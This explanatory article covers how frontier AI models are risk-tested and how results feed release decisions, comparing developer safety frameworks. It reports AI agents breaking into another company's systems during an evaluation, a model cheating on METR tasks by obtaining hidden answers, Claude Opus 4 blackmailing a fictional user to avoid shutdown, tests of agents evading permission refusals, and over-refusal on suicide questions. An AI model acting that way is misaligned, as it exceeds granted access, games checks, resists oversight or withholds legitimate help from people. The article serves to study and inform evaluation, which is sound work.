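# Building risk testing and evaluation systems for AI: who runs the tests and how results feed into release decisions

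## What is an AI risk test, and who can run one?

AI risk testing examines an AI model, before and after people begin to use it, for signs that it could cause serious harm. The basic unit is the risk evaluation, a structured test of whether a model could cause such harm or whether its safeguards would prevent it. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy of the company behind ChatGPT, covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies that build the models do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard reported in November 2026. Outside firms, non-profit organisations and government institutes do the rest.

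AI risk testing took its present form in 2023. In July, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and let outside experts do some of the testing. In November, the British government hosted ministers and developers at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Around the time of the summit, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two government testing institutes. Developers also published the first safety frameworks in those months. These are policies that name levels of dangerous ability and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates OpenAI's first to December 2023. Under that OpenAI policy, one team ran the evaluations and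 reported to an advisory group. Independent testing is slightly older. In 2022, Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded ARC Evals, a testing group inside the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that the group split off in December 2023 and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit.

### From a threat to a release decision

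Help with a cyberattack is a useful example because every step of the testing process has a public example. The work starts with a description of the threat: who might attack what, how a model would help, and how bad the result could be. OpenAI describes two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stated safeguards become required. A model at the "High" level removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model at the "Critical" level could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks with no human involved, or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI fears that a single actor could use a Critical model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself. It requires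 protections against misuse before a High model is released, and safeguards during development for a Critical model.

Testers can't let a model attack a real power company, so they build a task that represents the threat. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. The simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only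 that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. It could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

A tester can also make the task more like a real attack. Irregular, a commercial security-testing firm, gives models current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw, and sets an objective that it can verify they have met. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 solved 86 of 226 such challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. Even these tests differ from real attacks in places. For example, during one successful attack on a browser component, the test set-up had switched off a protection that ordinary users have on.

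A test's result depends as much on the tester's effort as on the task. This effort, called elicitation, consists of the prompts, tools, computing time and extra training used to get a model to show its full ability. OpenAI tries to match what a capable attacker could extract, so it uses the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best supporting software it can find. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for an attempt on its simulated network, and performance was still rising at that limit. A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the limit was too low. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends this point to risk evaluations in general, where the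 worst behaviour testers find is usually a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

Then someone compares the score with the threshold, which takes judgment. OpenAI treats certain scores on its automated tests as a warning sign, and people weigh the rest of the evidence. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can produce working attacks on known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts then tested it on a hardened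 browser and a hardened operating system, and in both it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold.

That threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the published examples from the expert assessment involve two. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious interpretation, but this was a judgement, and other people could have reached a different one from the same scores.

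The last step is the release decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company insiders reads the test reports and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The company can also choose a partial release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two months later it released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers only, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, entirely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions this as a case where the company needed more time to meet its own standards.

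### Kinds of test, and what exactly goes under test

The simulated network attack is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability is only part of risk. A model that can break into networks does more harm if it does so without being asked, or if anyone can get it to do so.

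A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving its user. OpenAI built one after its agents (models working through long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. The new test gave models the hardest tasks from that evaluation and placed a tempting target nearby, so a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went for the target in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. This is encouraging about Astra in that setting, but OpenAI later added to its published results that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability elsewhere.

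A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring work against someone trying to misuse the model. On OpenAI's set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. An automated attacker adapts to the model's answers and gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds dangerous help in all *n*. If a model withheld such help in 99 of every 100 attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would pass a 100-attempt test only about 37% of the time. Both measures leave out the extra filters that surround the model in ordinary use, so they describe only one layer of protection.

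Playing the attacker in this way is called red teaming, and the attackers may be people or other AI models. They often work toward a harmful request gradually. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's research in which a simulated user asks how to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, then moves through a series of harmless-looking questions to a plan for a romance scam. Companies also use red teaming to test their own security. OpenAI, for example, has its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the sealed systems where it trains them.

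A test result also applies to only one version of a model. Developers save a model many times during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. About a month after its first report on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. The newer checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved a second simulation that the earlier one had not solved, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

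Risk begins before a model's release, because the company that built it often starts using it internally well before then, for instance to write its own software. This is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company now runs tests of Astra's behaviour that can block internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further, arguing that an outsider who sees only the final checkpoint arrives too late for anything that goes wrong earlier.

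The public usually learns the results from a system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI published the card for Astra on the day of release and amended it on three later dates that month, once to correct scores from a wrongly configured health evaluation. Developers choose how much to include, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that they sometimes give little detail about how they reached a result.

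### Four kinds of tester

The developer knows the most about its model because it has every checkpoint, the training history and the records of internal use. It can also change the model quickly. A hired firm such as Irregular has specialist expertise that the developer may lack. Non-profit evaluators include METR and SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets access to their products without paying for all the computing power it uses. METR itself has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A government body can build up a record of results over years. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the British institute has run the same tests of cyber skill since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier systems. Governments may also have information that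 companies are not allowed to see. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

| Tester | What it usually knows | What it can see | Who pays | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model; all earlier results | Everything | The developer | Any change, delay or restriction |
| Hired firm | One specialism, such as attacking software | What the contract grants | Usually the developer | Nothing |
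| Non-profit evaluator | One specialism; often several companies' models | What the developer grants, often only for days | Mostly donors; some free access from developers | Nothing |
| Government body | Several companies' models; sometimes secret material | What the developer grants or the law requires | Taxpayers | Depends on the country, often nothing |

The entries describe typical cases, and there are exceptions. Outside testers sometimes get very little time. SecureBio had four business days with Astra before its release, according to a SecureBio disclosure cited by NPR. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, are outside assessors who work inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture.

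An outside tester who finds a danger can rarely do more than report it and hope the company acts. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, the company had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response tied to the finding. Companies may well have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, which the study's method cannot detect.

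### Setting the standard, running the test, making the decision

Any testing scheme has three jobs to assign: setting the standard, which means choosing what to test and what result is too dangerous; running the tests; and deciding what happens to the model. OpenAI does all three for its own models, with outsiders helping on the tests. In August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical threshold, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains that threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This need not be sinister, since OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model got that far, but it does mean that the company under test can change the standard without anyone else's consent.

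Other designs separate the roles in part. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI, a private firm, announced that it would write tests with the American institute and run them itself. Developers could volunteer for testing and choose whether the government saw the results. Scale announced no score at which a developer should hold a model back, so developers still set the standard for release and decided whether to release.

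Evaluators have also begun to write standards for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company they assess. Those terms would protect how the test is run but would not change who makes the release decision. In medicines regulation, by contrast, the manufacturer usually pays for and runs the trials, while a public agency sets the standard of evidence and decides whether the drug goes on sale.

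## How does a developer turn its own tests into a release decision?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release, and each has published a safety framework explaining how. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features such policies share, including conditions for halting development, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for changing the policy. The details vary a lot, so one company could release a model that another would hold back.

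### OpenAI

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI gave each model one of four ratings in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) quotes the rule that OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated "high" or lower.

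The April 2025 version replaced this. OpenAI now tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (using models to speed up AI research). Persuasion is no longer on the list. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a High model gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. A Critical model lets an expert develop a dangerous new weapon, or carries out the whole process of making a weapon without a human. In self-improvement, a High model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. A Critical model fully automates AI research. One sign of this would be that,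 for several months, OpenAI made each generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

In 2025, OpenAI required safeguards during the development of a Critical model but had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough. It committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified them. It had to return to this question, the hardest part of the rule, with Astra.

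OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gets two reports from staff, one on what a model can do and one on how well its safeguards work. It can recommend going ahead, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject their advice. The board oversees the leadership through its Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports from management.

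Most of this process concerns release to the public, but in November 2026 OpenAI described a sequence that starts earlier. A model moves from research to internal deployment to external deployment, and must pass a safety review before each move. The review before internal deployment concentrates on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, because staff are about to give it real work and access. Before external deployment, the company must also deal with deliberate misuse and with failures that are rare in any one conversation but likely across millions.

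The evidence described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* includes tests of whether GPT-6.2 models acting as agents get around explicit refusals of permission, hide obstacles from the user, take destructive actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI also counts signs of misaligned behaviour during training and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue or modify the training run. So by the time the Safety Advisory Group considers a release, OpenAI has already made several decisions about the model that outsiders rarely see.

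OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date back to 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text is probably still in force. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

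OpenAI may no longer have a separate team for the evaluations its framework depends on. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team and moved the work into other groups. This is a second-hand account on a personal blog.

### Anthropic

Anthropic changed the form of its framework in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, has a table with two sets of safety measures for each threshold. One set is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other is what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to take those measures if its competitors do not.

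The table covers four kinds of danger:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** a model replaces one of the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.
- **Sabotage:** a model has enough access and independence inside an important organisation, such as an AI company, that it could plausibly do lasting damage if it pursued goals of its own.
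- **Automated research:** a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

Anthropic defines this doubling as two years of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. The combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so achieving that in one year would meet the definition. Doubling the output of Anthropic's researchers might not meet it, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

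The two columns differ most where the danger is greatest. For known weapons, Anthropic will maintain its existing protections, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. It expects these to meet its recommendation for the industry. For new weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model. It thinks this would probably require roughly "SL4", a demanding security level defined by the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to extend the existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on early detection. It doesn't say that it expects this to meet the recommendation.

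Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it believes its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It describes the commitments about who makes decisions in the third version of its policy as similar to the earlier ones. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had the safeguards it needed. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the labs' 2025 policies, notes that high-risk cases also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

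Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of changes that since April the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These new powers help the trust find out about a risky release but do not let it veto one.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, these levels cover misuse (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation), the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Google added manipulation in that version, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list. The two companies had access to much the same research, so a framework's list of risks partly reflects the company's judgement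 about which harms warrant thresholds.

Google sets alert thresholds in its tests low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google requires a response plan. If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use, before general release. For the most advanced levels of AI research ability, it requires a safety case before large-scale internal use as well.

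Company councils make the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the relevant clause, which lists an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google Trust & Compliance Council, joined by "and/or". These councils approve plans, whereas OpenAI's advisory group only recommends them. The clause doesn't specify which council has to approve what, so an outsider could not use it to work out who was responsible for a particular release.

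| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, loss of control |
| Crossing a threshold requires | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | The company's own planned measures, explained in Risk Reports | A response plan and a safety case |
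| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with outside review of some Risk Reports | Staff who prepare the plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 rules | One or more company councils |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board | The approval clause names no one |

### Threshold rules, safety cases and competitor clauses

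OpenAI's 2023 scorecard is the clearest example of a threshold rule, in which a company decides in advance what test result is too dangerous and what must happen if a model reaches it. Such a rule is easy to understand, and an outsider who knows the scores can check whether the company followed it. It works less well when the threshold is a paragraph of description or the required response is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, credits the new framework with explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, which leaves little for anyone to hold the company to.

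*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A company using one may release a model only if it can explain why the model is safe, whereas a threshold rule lets it go ahead unless a test finds a problem. Under a safety case, a danger that nobody has tested for therefore counts against release. The method comes from older safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and the paper draws on their experience to rethink how AI developers apply it.

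The context matters because a model may be safe for a hundred known customers and unsafe for the general public. The word "acceptably" matters too, because *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, although a safety case makes that decision easier to see.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding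 a model for cheating on its tasks, track how often it recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop. They should also keep records that nobody can alter and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically.

These guidelines are still early. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so OpenAI could follow all of them and still decide on a release under the 2025 thresholds.

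The third approach takes account of what other companies do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

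Anthropic promises to act in line with its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This adds a requirement when competitors behave well, whereas OpenAI starts with a requirement and allows an exception when a competitor behaves badly.

### One model under three rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a company has built a model called Larch. In tests, Larch completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks on defended company networks, and its refusals and filters stopped 92% of attempts to misuse it. In 4 of 200 trials, it attacked a computer that was not part of its task. A rival already sells an equally able model whose safeguards stop only 60% of misuse attempts.

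Under the first approach, a threshold rule, the company decided last year that a model is dangerous if it completes at least 5 of 10 simulated attacks, and that a dangerous model needs safeguards that stop 95% of attempts before anyone outside the company can use it. Larch completed enough attacks to count as dangerous, and its safeguards stop only 92% of attempts, so the company holds it back. An improvement of three percentage points would be enough to release it. The 4 unrequested attacks would not affect the decision, because the company set no threshold for them. If Larch had completed only 4 of the 10 simulated attacks, the company could have released it with no filters.

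With a safety case, the company has to argue that a particular release is safe enough. For a public release, the argument fails. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 57% chance of getting past safeguards that stop 92% of attempts. Raising that rate to 95% satisfied the threshold rule, but it still leaves a 40% chance, which is too high for the safety case. The company would need other evidence, for example that it notices persistent attackers and cuts them off after a few attempts.

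A release to 50 security firms is easier to defend because the company knows who they are and few of them will try to misuse the model. But the company still has to account for the 4 unrequested attacks, which customers' good intentions can't prevent. If the firms agree to run Larch only on isolated networks, the company might be able to justify releasing it to them, though still not to the public.

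If the threshold rule included a competitor clause like OpenAI's, the company could conclude that releasing Larch would add little to the danger, because attackers can already buy a rival's equally able model with much weaker protection. It could then announce that it is lowering its requirement from 95% to 90% and release Larch to everyone. Its safeguards would still be far better than the rival's. A company with a commitment like Anthropic's could reach the same result more directly, because the rival's conduct would mean that the stricter requirement never applied.

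If the rival improved its filters to 97% the next day, both clauses would favour holding Larch back, although nothing about Larch had changed. The argument for releasing it also depends on the claim that a second dangerous model adds little risk beyond the first. That may be true if both give attackers the same help, but it is less convincing if the rival is about to withdraw its model or if Larch is much cheaper to use. The company making this judgement also profits from the release.

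### Can a company be bound by a rule it can rewrite?

A weakness of all three rules is that the company can change them. The most important example so far is Anthropic's pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy on 24 February 2026 that dropped this unconditional commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

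Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, keeping the pledge could make the world less safe.

Measurement was a problem too. Anthropic now writes that it can't specify in detail, in advance, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be sufficient. Two weeks before it dropped the pledge, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A company in that position might have to guess whether to stop work.

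*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, says such pledges were partly meant to create urgency. A company that has declared it can't safely train a certain model without a certain protection has a strong reason to get that protection ready in time. Anthropic hopes to keep this pressure through its Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which list safety goals against which it publicly grades its own progress. It calls them "public goals" and not hard commitments. Missing one would embarrass the company but not stop its work, which the old pledge required when a safeguard wasn't ready.

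Critics can reply that the pledge was valuable because it was unconditional. Any developer can argue that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals, and if they all accept the argument, nobody stops. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, worries in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also points out that the new reports and roadmaps still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. And Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected that pausing would let reckless competitors pull ahead, a situation it concedes had not yet arisen.

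GovAI still thinks that, on balance, it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it would not follow in practice. This is a reasonable defence of the announcement, but it requires accepting most of the objection. If Anthropic would not have kept the pledge under pressure, outsiders who relied on it between 2023 and 2026 had a weaker assurance than they thought.

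Smaller changes fit the same pattern. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated that standard for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat more closely. Each change may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed all of them, but in each case Anthropic itself decided to change a rule it was bound by.

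The objection is therefore largely right about what these frameworks can compel. A company can replace its rule when it no longer wants to follow it, if its leadership and board agree. Publishing the rule still has some effect, because the company has to change it openly and give reasons that others can attack. Critics learned what Anthropic had given up by comparing its 2025 and 2026 policies. If the rule were unpublished, a company could lower its standards between releases without outsiders knowing.

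In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties, rather than companies, decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. It suggests that this could be done through national regulation or, in the shorter term, by independent auditors or standards bodies under voluntary agreements.

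## How much can a test result tell us?

Threshold rules and safety cases both depend on test results. A high score on a capability evaluation is good evidence that a model has an ability. For example, a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whatever later tests find. A low score is only weak evidence that the ability is missing, because more elicitation might have raised the score.

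### The effect of the test set-up

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra played the same games in two set-ups. The games came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar computer games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other. The benchmark measures how well a model learns, not how dangerous it is, but the choice of set-up can also distort the result of a test for a dangerous ability.

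The two set-ups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long games so that Astra could reuse earlier work. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off, compared with 17.5% in the Standard harness at the "low" reasoning setting. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

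OpenAI had already noticed the problem with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's surprise when Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same effect.

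Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant to risk, because an attacker will use whatever features are available. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can mislead. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

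Even the computers that run a test can affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing the infrastructure alone can move coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. A company that chose between two models on such a small margin might be relying on a difference in how the servers were set up.

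### What counts as a success

A high score shows an ability only if the model did the task as intended. According to Business Standard, Anthropic worries that a model may have seen the test questions during training or may find a shortcut to a passing mark.

METR (2026) ran into the shortcut problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to measure the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In some tasks, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

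METR then had to decide how to score those attempts, and the choice changed its estimate by a factor of more than 20.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

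Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR had already warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only the lowest of the three estimates is below 16 hours, and its interval extends well above that.

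METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible use of the available evidence, but some of that evidence came from the company whose model METR was assessing.

Scoring is just as important in tests of how a model treats its users. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) points out that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan gives one of the paper's examples. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person who needed to be directed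 to help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a simulated conversation, so the model can score much lower than it would if each message were scored separately. Errors can also come from the grader, which is often a second AI model. Business Standard lists Anthropic's concerns that such graders may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer.

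Even a clear positive result in a propensity evaluation may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. In May 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until it blackmailed the user. In July, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many studies of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions.

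Researchers who run these studies reply that extreme examples help to identify real dangers. That is fair, and the blackmail experiment did show that a model could resort to blackmail, but it did not measure how often the model would do so in a real workplace.

### What a clean result is worth

Even with a good set-up and a fair scoring rule, a model can pass by luck. Suppose a tester runs a simulated attack *n* times, each run is independent, and the model fails every time. If its true chance of success in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

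*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 10 runs, the upper bound on its success rate is 26%, so it could still succeed about one time in four. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester needs 59 failures in a row to lower the bound to about 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

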